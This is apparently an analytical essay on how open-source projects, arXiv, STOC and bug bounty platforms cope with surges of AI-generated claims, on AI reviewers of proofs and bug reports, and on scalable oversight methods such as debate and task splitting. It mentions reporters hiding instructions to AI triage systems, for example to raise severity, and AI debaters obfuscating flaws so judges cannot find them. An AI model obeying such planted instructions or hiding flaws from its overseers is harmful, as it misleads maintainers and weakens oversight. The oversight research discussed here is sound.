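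Suppose also that 15% of the claims are right, which is close to curl's recent rate, so nine of the 60 are right. If the team picks claims at random, it will find three of the nine on average, and the other six will wait or get lost. After ten weeks the pile will hold 400 claims, about 60 of them right, and clearing it would take 20 weeks even if nothing new arrived.

If people then send another 60 claims a week, all of them wrong, the team will find only 1.5 correct claims a week, because half its checks will go to the new ones.

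To find more right claims, the team needs a rule that turns away wrong claims more often than right ones. If a rule turned away 40 of the original 60 claims at random, the team could check all the rest, but it would still find only three right ones. The benefit would be that people got their answers sooner.

Faster checking can also just move the backlog to a later stage. Tao expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and then verified proofs to pile up faster than people can write readable versions. Next, he expects proofs that are both correct and well written to overwhelm the volunteers who referee for journals, and finally published results to become too numerous for mathematicians to work into textbooks and standard theory. He calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" and points out that refereeing was under strain before AI.

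In the example, a proof assistant that could check all 60 claims would confirm nine a week. If referees had time for only three, the other six would still be waiting, even though everyone would know they were correct. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining and refereeing. That might make more hours available for the later stages, which limits on submissions cannot do.

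### What a deposit would change

Some people suggested that curl charge submitters for each report. A refundable deposit is milder, because submitters get the money back if their claim is right.

Let B be the reward, *c* the cost of the submitter's effort, *d* the deposit, and *p* the chance that the claim is right. The submitter gains *p*B on average, spends *c*, and loses the deposit with probability 1 − *p*. Submitting pays if *p*B − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d* is more than zero, which means:

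**p > (c + d) ÷ (B + d)**

If the reward is $2,000 and AI has cut the cost of a report to $1, then without a deposit, submitting is profitable on average whenever the report has more than a 0.05% (1 in 2,000) chance of being right. A $50 deposit, refunded only if the report is right, raises that threshold to 51/2,050, or about 2.5%. A 15% threshold would require a deposit of about $350.

Now suppose that 20 of the team's 60 weekly claims have a 43% chance of being right and the other 40 have a 1% chance. On average nine are right, as before. With a $50 deposit, the 40 weak claims are no longer worth submitting, so the team can check all 20 strong ones. It then finds an average of 8.6 right claims a week instead of three, and misses 0.4 from the weak group. This example overstates the deposit's benefit because the two groups are so different. If every claim had a 15% chance of being right,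 a $50 deposit would deter nobody.

The calculation also assumes that submitters know their chances. Many of the people who sent junk reports to curl believed them, and someone who is 90% sure will readily risk $50. Jim Sanborn's non-refundable $50 charge didn't stop the rise in wrong guesses at Kryptos.

A deposit shuts out people who can't afford it, such as students and researchers in poor countries, and people who have no easy way to pay. It also discourages anyone who found a fault by accident and only wanted to help. Without a reward, the formula requires a chance above 100%, so a deposit makes no sense for curl, which no longer pays for reports.

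Submitters also have to trust the people who decide whether they get their money back. Most of the reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Keeping the deposit in such cases would discourage reports that maintainers want. A bounty program could instead refund the deposit for any real bug and give forfeited deposits to charity, so that maintainers gain nothing by rejecting a report.

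The deposit can be something other than money. In First Proof's third batch, a wrong answer lost points, and researchers who post papers on arXiv now risk a similar penalty.

### arXiv's suspensions and cap

arXiv is the main website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is a proper piece of research on a suitable topic, but they don't referee it. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every 4.5 papers.

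Mathematics submissions have grown especially fast. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared the first eight months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Total arXiv submissions rose by 26.8%, from 181,595 to 230,322, while the mathematics listings rose by 33.5%. The researchers also compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other fields that had closely tracked it until the end of 2025, and mathematics finished 11.9% above that mix. This figure leaves out any growth that AI caused in every field, so it could be well below AI's full effect.

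arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder noted that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, though moderators had let them through. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv said that it would suspend people for a year if they submitted unchecked AI output, and in October it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

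The suspension applies only to blatant cases. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples would include citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers. After the year, some authors must get work through peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

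The rule requires such strong evidence that it should catch very few careful authors, but it also misses most bad papers. A false proof with genuine references passes, and so does any paper whose author asks a second model to check the citations. Sigurðsson says that detection tools soon stop being useful because AI changes and users react to what arXiv does. The Inside Higher Ed headline *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) summed up the doubts about whether arXiv's staff could apply the rule to so many papers.

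The October cap is much easier to enforce, because a computer can check whether an author has already submitted two papers that month. It adds to a 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count too, as the Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) explained, because they have already taken up a moderator's time. An author who submits a weak paper may therefore lose half the month's allowance.

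Submissions kept rising after both the suspension rule and the cap:

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Latest limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,569 | Three active submissions per person |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | One-year suspension for unchecked AI output |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Two submissions a month per person |

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record number of submissions in October. The total was 4.4% higher than September's, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month isn't enough to show whether the cap slowed the growth, and nobody knows how many papers people would have sent without it.

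The cap was unlikely to reduce total submissions by much, because it affects few people. Nee and colleagues found that the share of mathematics authors with at least ten papers in eight months more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but only to 0.49%, and ten papers in eight months is well under two a month. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, since the limit applies to whoever submits the paper, and telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do this.

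Still, a cap that affects few people could help moderators a lot. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. If he is right, the cap should shorten delays and reduce rejections, and total submissions are the wrong measure of its effect.

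Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its volunteers' hours determine how much science people can publish each month. A researcher who works with AI and automated laboratories may go from a question to a result in days, then have to wait because they have used the month's two submissions. This delay is a real drawback, but removing the cap wouldn't give moderators more time, so the same papers would wait in arXiv's queue along with everyone else's. Under the cap, prolific authors can at least choose which of their own papers go first, and they usually know better than a moderator which are the best. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

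### STOC's names, videos and five papers

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. Such an author might have a correct proof but be unable to answer basic questions about it on stage.

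They also expected far more papers. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just seen increases of 50% and 66%, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. STOC's 99-member committee therefore adopted several rules for the 2027 conference as an experiment:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
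- Authors must give their names, and all of them must be human.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers can use language models but must disclose substantive use.

The committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable forecast, and STOC's public list showed 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, every member would have about 50, although outside reviewers share the work. The limit of five papers per person prevents anyone from submitting fifty AI-generated papers, but it doesn't limit the total if thousands of people submit one each.

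STOC also required authors to submit each paper to arXiv before the conference deadline of 2 November, which may explain part of arXiv's record number of submissions in October. An author with five papers and no co-authors couldn't have posted them all that month without exceeding arXiv's cap.

The video is the most interesting of the rules because it takes much more work for the submitter than for the reviewer. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author must give the talk on camera, so AI can only help with preparation such as the slides. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

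In the deposit formula, the video raises *c*, the cost of effort. Somebody who understands the proof might need an afternoon to record one, while somebody who doesn't would first have to learn the material or memorise a script. Memorising a script might well work, because viewers can't interrupt a recording with a question the way Tao interrupted van Doorn. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours. Ten-minute live conversations with one author of each paper would take less than half as long and be harder to fake, but scheduling them would be a lot of work.

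The video rule also excludes correct proofs that nobody understands yet. STOC's organisers intend this, since the conference is meant for people to learn from one another. The rule would suit a bug bounty poorly, because a maintainer would want to know about a serious fault even if the reporter could barely explain it. The rule may also disadvantage good researchers who speak poorly on camera or in English, though they can ask the committee chair for an exception.

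### Bans, and who decides what AI wrote

A ban on AI-assisted work could cut the number of claims, but to enforce it, somebody has to work out which claims AI helped with. LakeCTF doesn't try to enforce its ban, and MathOverflow relies on moderators to recognise AI-generated mathematics.

A dispute over enforcing a ban on AI-written answers led to a moderators' strike at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release, because they often looked good but were wrong. Volunteer moderators deleted posts and suspended users they believed were breaking the rule. At the end of May 2023, the company that owns the site told them to stop in most cases, arguing that they were punishing too many innocent people. Moderators across the company's sites went on strike from 5 June until August,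 when the two sides agreed on what moderators could treat as evidence of AI use.

The ban stayed in place. The two sides disagreed about how often moderators misidentified AI-written answers, but neither could measure this because nobody had a reliable list of which answers AI had written. Moderators who delete answers for being wrong avoid this problem, but they need to know enough programming to spot the mistakes, which is work the ban was meant to save them.

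SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, began with a rule that was easier to apply. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers *about* AI for around three months, according to its director, Cohen. Moderators can see what a paper is about in seconds, whether or not AI wrote it. The pause gave them a rest and gave SocArXiv time to write a permanent policy, but it kept out careful studies of language models along with worthless ones. SocArXiv did accept some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

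SocArXiv's permanent policy relies on human judgement. It won't defer to automated systems or get into a technological arms race, and it makes "no promise of an algorithmically pure policy". Its decisions will probably be inconsistent, and it has promised to handle appeals as best it can. Cohen is happy for authors to take AI-written papers to a server that accepts them, such as aiXiv. Because other servers exist, mistakenly rejecting a paper is less serious than mistakenly rejecting a report of a security fault, which only the affected project can fix.

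Lehalle (2026) writes in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that several journals have gone further and stopped evaluating new manuscripts altogether because of automated submissions. Lehalle cites the editors of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. Closing is easy to enforce, but it turns away good papers along with bad ones, and their authors will probably submit to journals that are still open.

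### Choosing a limit

| Limit | Can a community enforce it? | Good work it turns away |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI use | Poorly, as AI writing gets harder to recognise | All correct AI-assisted claims, and some human work that looks like AI |
| Disclosure of AI use | Only if people lose nothing by admitting it | Almost none |
| Cap per person | Yes, if opening a second account is difficult | Little, though prolific authors have to wait |
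| Deposit | Yes | Claims from people who can't pay or won't risk it |
| Suspension for invented references | Yes, when the evidence is plain | Very little |
| Video by an author | Yes, though it can't show that nobody wrote the speaker a script | Correct results that nobody can explain yet |
| Priority for people with a good record | Yes, if people keep one identity | Claims from newcomers |

Disclosure fails when admitting to AI use hurts the submitter, which is probably why curl's question about AI use soon stopped working. Tao says the outcome to avoid at all costs is authors using AI covertly because they fear criticism. STOC is more likely to get honest answers because it allows AI use and suggests that all papers include a paragraph on it, even those written without AI. But reviewers still have to check whether an honest submitter's proof is right, so disclosure does little to shorten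 the queue.

For most communities, a cap on each person's submissions is the best place to start. It takes almost no work to run, no one has to guess who used AI, and it makes people choose which of their claims to submit. People can get around a cap by opening new accounts, just as they could get around curl's bans. arXiv's endorsement rule makes this harder, but it also hinders researchers who don't know anyone established in their field.

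Favoring people with a good record could raise the share of claims that are correct more than a cap would, because a record predicts which claims are worth reading. Harry Sintonen earned so many of the curl bounty's payouts that a maintainer with limited time would have been sensible to open his reports first. But if mathematicians had read only claims from people with a record, they would have ignored Price and Barreto, who went on to resolve Problem 1196.

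A team could guard against this by setting aside some of its time for newcomers. With 40 hours a week, it could spend 30 on people whose earlier claims held up and 10 on newcomers chosen at random. It would then check five newcomers' claims a week, and anyone who was right would move to the faster queue.

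## Can AI systems do the checking?

Limits on submissions shorten the queue, but somebody still has to check the submissions that remain. AI reviewers could do some of that work cheaply. *Agents vs. agents*, from the software company Elastic, estimates that an AI assessment of a bug report costs about $2, while a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes. When an AI reviewer points to an error, people can check that spot and decide whether the reviewer is right. A review that finds no errors is much harder to interpret.

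### Setting up an AI reviewer

The simplest method, Price's, is to have a fresh copy of the chatbot criticise the proof. The fresh copy matters because a model tends to go along with reasoning it has just produced. Shurui Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that authors believe their own proofs, "and so do models". In Rethlas, a proof-writing system Liu helped build, the writing component keeps its notes between rounds, but each draft goes to a fresh reviewer that sees only the draft and its references.

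One reading can miss an error, so people often ask for several and count the objections. If a single objection is enough to reject a proof, adding reviewers makes it more likely that a correct proof is rejected. If each of 12 reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, 46% of correct proofs will get at least one rejection. Nie, Ye and colleagues tried this rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), using 16 readings of each solution to a set of First Proof problems. With both of the models they tested, the rule rejected more than a tenth of the correct solutions.

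Their own system, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from judging them:

1. A model splits the proof in two and then splits each half again. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its halves and its quarters.
2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors, with the whole proof still available to it.
3. A second copy of the model takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each suspected error.
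4. The system rejects the proof if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one error are "serious".

The researchers expected that confirming an error would be easier than finding one. In one test, a model rated a wrong solution as more doubtful than a right one 68% of the time, but it distinguished a serious objection from a harmless one 90% of the time. The 90% figure is less certain because another AI system had labeled the objections as serious or harmless.

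### How many right claims a filter throws away

Any reviewer can catch every wrong claim by rejecting everything. A community that uses an AI reviewer as a filter therefore needs to know its false rejection rate, the share of correct claims that it rejects. Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions and measured how many wrong ones it caught. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download:

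| Wrong solutions rejected | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify, a set of competition problems | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 readings | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify, with extra training for the judging step | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A single reading couldn't keep to the 5% limit on the Putnam or First Proof solutions at all.

The team that can check 20 claims a week receives 60, of which nine are right. If it picked 20 at random, it would find three right ones on average. If it first filtered the claims with OSVerify, and OSVerify performed at the untrained First Proof rate, about 30 claims would be left and the team would find an average of 5.7 right ones a week. The filter would also discard a right claim about once every two weeks without anyone noticing.

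The developers ran these tests themselves and chose each rejection threshold using the same solutions they reported results on. Only 35 of the First Proof solutions were correct, so a 5% limit on rejecting correct solutions allowed at most one such error. They ran a fairer test on Putnam problems, setting the threshold on one group of solutions and applying it to another. OSVerify rejected two of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones. The 16-vote method, with its threshold set the same way, rejected none of the 108 solutions.

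### From 700 Erdős problems to four new answers

Google DeepMind tested an AI reviewer on real open problems in December 2025. Its research agent, Aletheia, attempted the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and a reviewer inside the agent decided which answers were worth showing to people. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to them:

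| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the AI reviewer passed | 212 |
| Answers people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

The AI reviewer made the project possible, because the team couldn't have read answers to all 700 problems. But of the answers it passed that people could grade, more than two thirds were wrong, and people graded 50 answers for each one that was new. The study doesn't report how many of the other 488 attempts were right, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

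The human grading was also rough in places. Most of the mathematicians weren't experts in the relevant fields, so they first quickly cut the pool to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the original answer to Problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team used the answer from another run instead.

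Stronger models would probably produce fewer of the 137 flawed answers. The 50 answers that missed the point had a different cause. Aletheia didn't have the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often used another accepted meaning of a technical term, and its reviewer couldn't detect the mismatch. Supplying the definitions would fix many of these cases, but not those in which the site or Erdős had stated the problem wrongly.

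Checking the literature took the longest. The team's count of new solutions fell from nine to four as people found earlier ones. Aletheia also helped with this check. Before Barreto posted his proof of Problem 333 on Christmas Day, Aletheia had found that the problem was already solved, and Feng and colleagues write that this let them correct the claim quickly. Barreto is now one of the study's authors.

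### Errors that other reviewers had missed

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with a leading model, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints. It found a nontrivial mistake in each, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

The test is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can find errors. Although it came from the tool's developers, other people could examine each mistake. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. It also gives a reason not to reject papers automatically, since a journal that rejected every paper with a nontrivial mistake would have turned away 11 papers whose main results were right.

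A more revealing case is a proof about the Manin constant, a number that compares two standard ways of measuring an elliptic curve. Mathematicians had conjectured for more than 50 years that it is always 1 or −1. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) describes in detail how AI systems found the proof. (Shurui Liu also worked on OSVerify, but the Nie on that paper is a different person.) The first attempt was presented as a proof of the whole conjecture, but Chi, Liu and Nie saw that it proved only a weaker statement.

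Once they had a full proof, Chi ran 12 independent checks of a draft, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify on the same draft with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found one. The draft wrongly claimed that, for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers (a number system that contains the ordinary fractions), the coefficients of a certain series are all ordinary fractions. The mistake affected three places in the proof, but OSVerify suggested a fix for each, and the theorem still held. When Liu ran OSVerify again with GPT-6 Astra, it found no more mistakes.

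Since the model was older, OSVerify's method probably helped it find the mistake. But Chi and colleagues don't describe a control in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the draft without OSVerify, so it might have found the mistake anyway.

In another case that Liu describes, an AI-assisted manuscript claimed to prove a 2022 conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error after Codex had reviewed the first draft. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

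### What twelve approvals are worth

Suppose that each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching an error, and that each one's success is unrelated to the others'. The chance that all 12 miss it is:

**(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096**

If the Manin checks had worked like this, the 12 approvals would have been excellent evidence. But reviewers that learned from similar data may overlook the same things. Suppose that 10% of errors lie in a shared blind spot, where no reviewer of this kind ever finds them, and that each reviewer catches half of the rest:

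| Number of reviews | Chance that all miss an error, if unrelated | Chance that all miss it, with a 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

After the first few reviews, more reviews of the same kind add almost nothing. If half of all drafts contain an error, a draft that passes 12 independent reviews has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of being wrong. If the reviews share the blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 11.

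The 10% figure is invented, but Nie and colleagues measured a similar levelling off. When they increased the number of readings from 16 to 64, the share of wrong First Proof solutions that the vote rejected stayed at about 36%. For wrong Putnam solutions, the share went from 41% to 40%.

The 12 reviewers could all have missed the Manin error even if each had some chance of catching it. If that chance were 5%, all 12 would miss it 54% of the time. Nie and colleagues report that people also overlooked the error, so it may have been hard to see. Whether an error is impossible for the reviewers to detect or just hard to see, 12 approvals are weak evidence that the draft doesn't contain it.

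Using different models should help when they miss different errors, but the Manin checks already used models from different companies. It may help more to give the reviewer a different task, such as examining one short passage, testing a lemma on small examples or looking up every citation.

Repeated revision makes a chatbot's approval even weaker evidence that a proof is correct. Each round of Price's method removes only the errors the chatbot can detect, so the last review comes back clean whether or not the proof is right. Someone who revises this way should save at least one reviewer for the final version.

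### AI triage of bug reports

Bug bounty platforms already let AI systems make some decisions. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports. The agents close reports that clearly are spam, duplicate another report, don't apply to the programme or describe no security fault. If the reporter comments on a closed report, it goes to a person, and the company running the programme can also reopen it.

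Lee is HackerOne's vice president of operations, and the company sells triage, so it has a commercial interest in these results. HackerOne says that the agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler decisions, but it doesn't give a false rejection rate, and appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone contests. HackerOne sorted about 2.4 times as many reports in October as it had a year earlier, but it had also hired more analysts and started requiring proof of identity, so the agents alone don't explain the increase.

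Elastic, which runs its own bounty on HackerOne, says it received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An AI system assesses each report in eight stages, including a check of whether a realistic attacker would gain anything they don't already have. A separate AI reviewer assesses the report before seeing the first analysis. If the reviewer fundamentally disagrees with that analysis, the system stops and passes both views to an engineer. People make the final decision on every report that reaches the system.

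Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports with known outcomes, and its decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. A program that rejected every report to curl would also agree with the maintainers about 85% of the time, because only about 15% of those reports describe a vulnerability. The system's acceptances are a more useful test. In a sample of 300 reports that Elastic used to improve the system's rules, people had at first accepted only 52% of the reports that the system marked for acceptance. Five rounds of changes to the rules raised this to 68%.

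Elastic doesn't give an overall false rejection rate either. When it ran the system on more than 3,300 past reports, it found that the system was too likely to reject reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The sample of 300 had too few of these reports to reveal the problem. The system also receives only the reports that HackerOne's own AI has sent on. If each of the two filters wrongly rejected a different 5% of valid reports, about 10% would be lost.

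Elastic describes two problems that would also affect AI reviewers elsewhere. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of its system accepted the reporter's description without checking it, so confidently written reports got generous assessments. Reporters can also hide instructions to the AI in the text, such as an order to raise the severity. Elastic's main defence is that the AI can't send messages or approve payments itself. Elastic's figures come from its own tests, and it sells the workflow software that runs the system, but it is unusually open about what went wrong.

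### Which jobs suit an AI reviewer

The evidence is strongest for using AI to find errors, because people can check each objection. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker reported an average of 5.9 possible mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Such a list would be useful to an author, but at the 83% confirmation rate, roughly one objection per paper would be a false alarm.

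AI reviewers can also help check whether a formal statement matches the original theorem. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated the main statements of 50 papers into Lean and reviewed them, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for mismatches. The models found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50, and in another seven they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. People confirmed the findings by hand. An expert reading a formal statement should therefore also have an AI reviewer's list of possible mismatches, though an empty list has the same weakness as a proof review that finds no errors.

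Using AI to rank a queue is also reasonable, as long as low-ranked claims stay in it. A correct claim with a poor score then gets read late instead of never. People should also read a random sample of the low-ranked claims to learn how often the AI reviewer is wrong about them. HackerOne could likewise sample the reports its agents close.

An AI system can try to reproduce a reported software fault rather than only give an opinion on it. Elastic's system runs the reporter's steps on a temporary machine with restricted network access, and it confirms the fault about half the time. When it doesn't, the reason is often that the reporter tested an old version or that the software was working as intended. An engineer still needs to check how the AI set up the test, because maintainers elsewhere have rejected many AI-made tests meant to reproduce faults.

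An AI reviewer's approval isn't yet enough for accepting a proof that no proof assistant has checked. The best counterargument is that people make mistakes too. Nie and colleagues found that five of the 42 solutions experts had labelled correct in the Hard2Verify set were wrong. If AI reviewers miss fewer errors than referees do, insisting on a referee could make the literature less reliable. But nobody has compared the two on the same new research papers, and most of Aletheia's correct answers failed for reasons unrelated to their logic.

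*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) shows how an author can report AI reviews honestly. Its proof came from about four days of work with OpenAI's Codex and then went through two outside AI-assisted audits. The author treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, calls the paper a preliminary report, and asks readers to point out any errors.

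## What do these communities show about supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors?

An AI reviewer can point to a possible error, but a person still has to decide whether the objection is right. Researchers in scalable oversight assume this person couldn't solve the problem alone and look for ways to make the decision easier. Their main methods resemble what mathematicians and software maintainers already do. Debate between AI systems resembles public fault-finding on a forum, training a prover against a verifier resembles formal proof, and splitting a task into checkable parts resembles asking for a reproducer.

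### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, which earns the reward in training. The researchers assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so both systems should do best by arguing for the truth.

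Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer objects to one step of the trace, which relies on a library.
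4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

The judge only has to look up the version number, not understand the whole change. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a judge's work as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must read to decide correctly, and argues that this number stays small even for complex tasks. The result is mathematical and assumes an ideal judge who, unlike a person, makes no mistakes.

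Problem 333 ended much like this example, since anyone could look up the 1977 paper without understanding Barreto's proof. Most other posts are less like a debate, where every answer gets an opponent, because nobody on a forum has to object. The 200-page papers on the Erdős site, for example, have no opponent. The Connes dispute had two determined sides, but nobody to judge between them.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

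*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The study covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group got "consultancy" instead, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the participant can ask questions.

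| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Judged a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Judged a debate, then voted, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain among people who judged debates alone is less impressive than it looks, because their score would have risen from 41% to about 50% even if the debates had only confused them into guessing. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, which is too few to establish that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% really differ. Discussion added nothing, because the people in the discussion groups had already reached 63.0% before they talked.

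People's confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements made after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A community could accept these confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, although only 28% of judgements were this confident.

Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of seven. When every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models and personas, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Variety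 among the judges helped here, as it should if copies of one model share blind spots.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for the mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested whether a critic helped weaker AI judges spot a stronger model's wrong answers to programming and logic problems. With three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judges' score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. It had no effect with the other two pairs.

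The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the need for judges to check claims fits the communities well. curl's maintainers run a reproducer before they believe a report, while some people following the Connes dispute just asked a chatbot which side was right.

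Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals changed nothing. Debate would then take much less work, at least for judging finished answers.

Very weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average with this method than with debate, but two stronger groups scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. These figures come from a single pair of advisers.

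### Splitting a task into parts

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei also proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Debate can use the same idea. In the software example, an argument about a whole program narrowed to one about a version number.

A good security report is already split into three claims: that certain input crashes the program, that an attacker could supply this input, and that the attacker would gain something by it. The first claim fits task splitting closely, since maintainers can settle it in minutes by running a reproducer. The other two fit less closely because they depend on the maintainers' judgement.

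Splitting fails when the parts are harder than the whole. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters sometimes broke an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent couldn't find the flaw, even when both sides knew there was one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
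3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator can give low probabilities to claims it can't assess, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then has to show that one of those claims should have had a higher probability, which it can't reliably do if it can't tell where the flaw is either.

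This protection causes some correct arguments to be rejected. Suppose a proof has 100 necessary steps whose errors are unrelated. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 90% chance. If the estimator lowers each step to 99%, the proof's chance drops to about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities change slightly. An argument with several independent lines of support meets this condition more easily than a long chain of steps does.

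The First Proof editors made the same tradeoff when they rejected the matroid solution, which relied on a fact that the referees thought was probably true but couldn't confirm.

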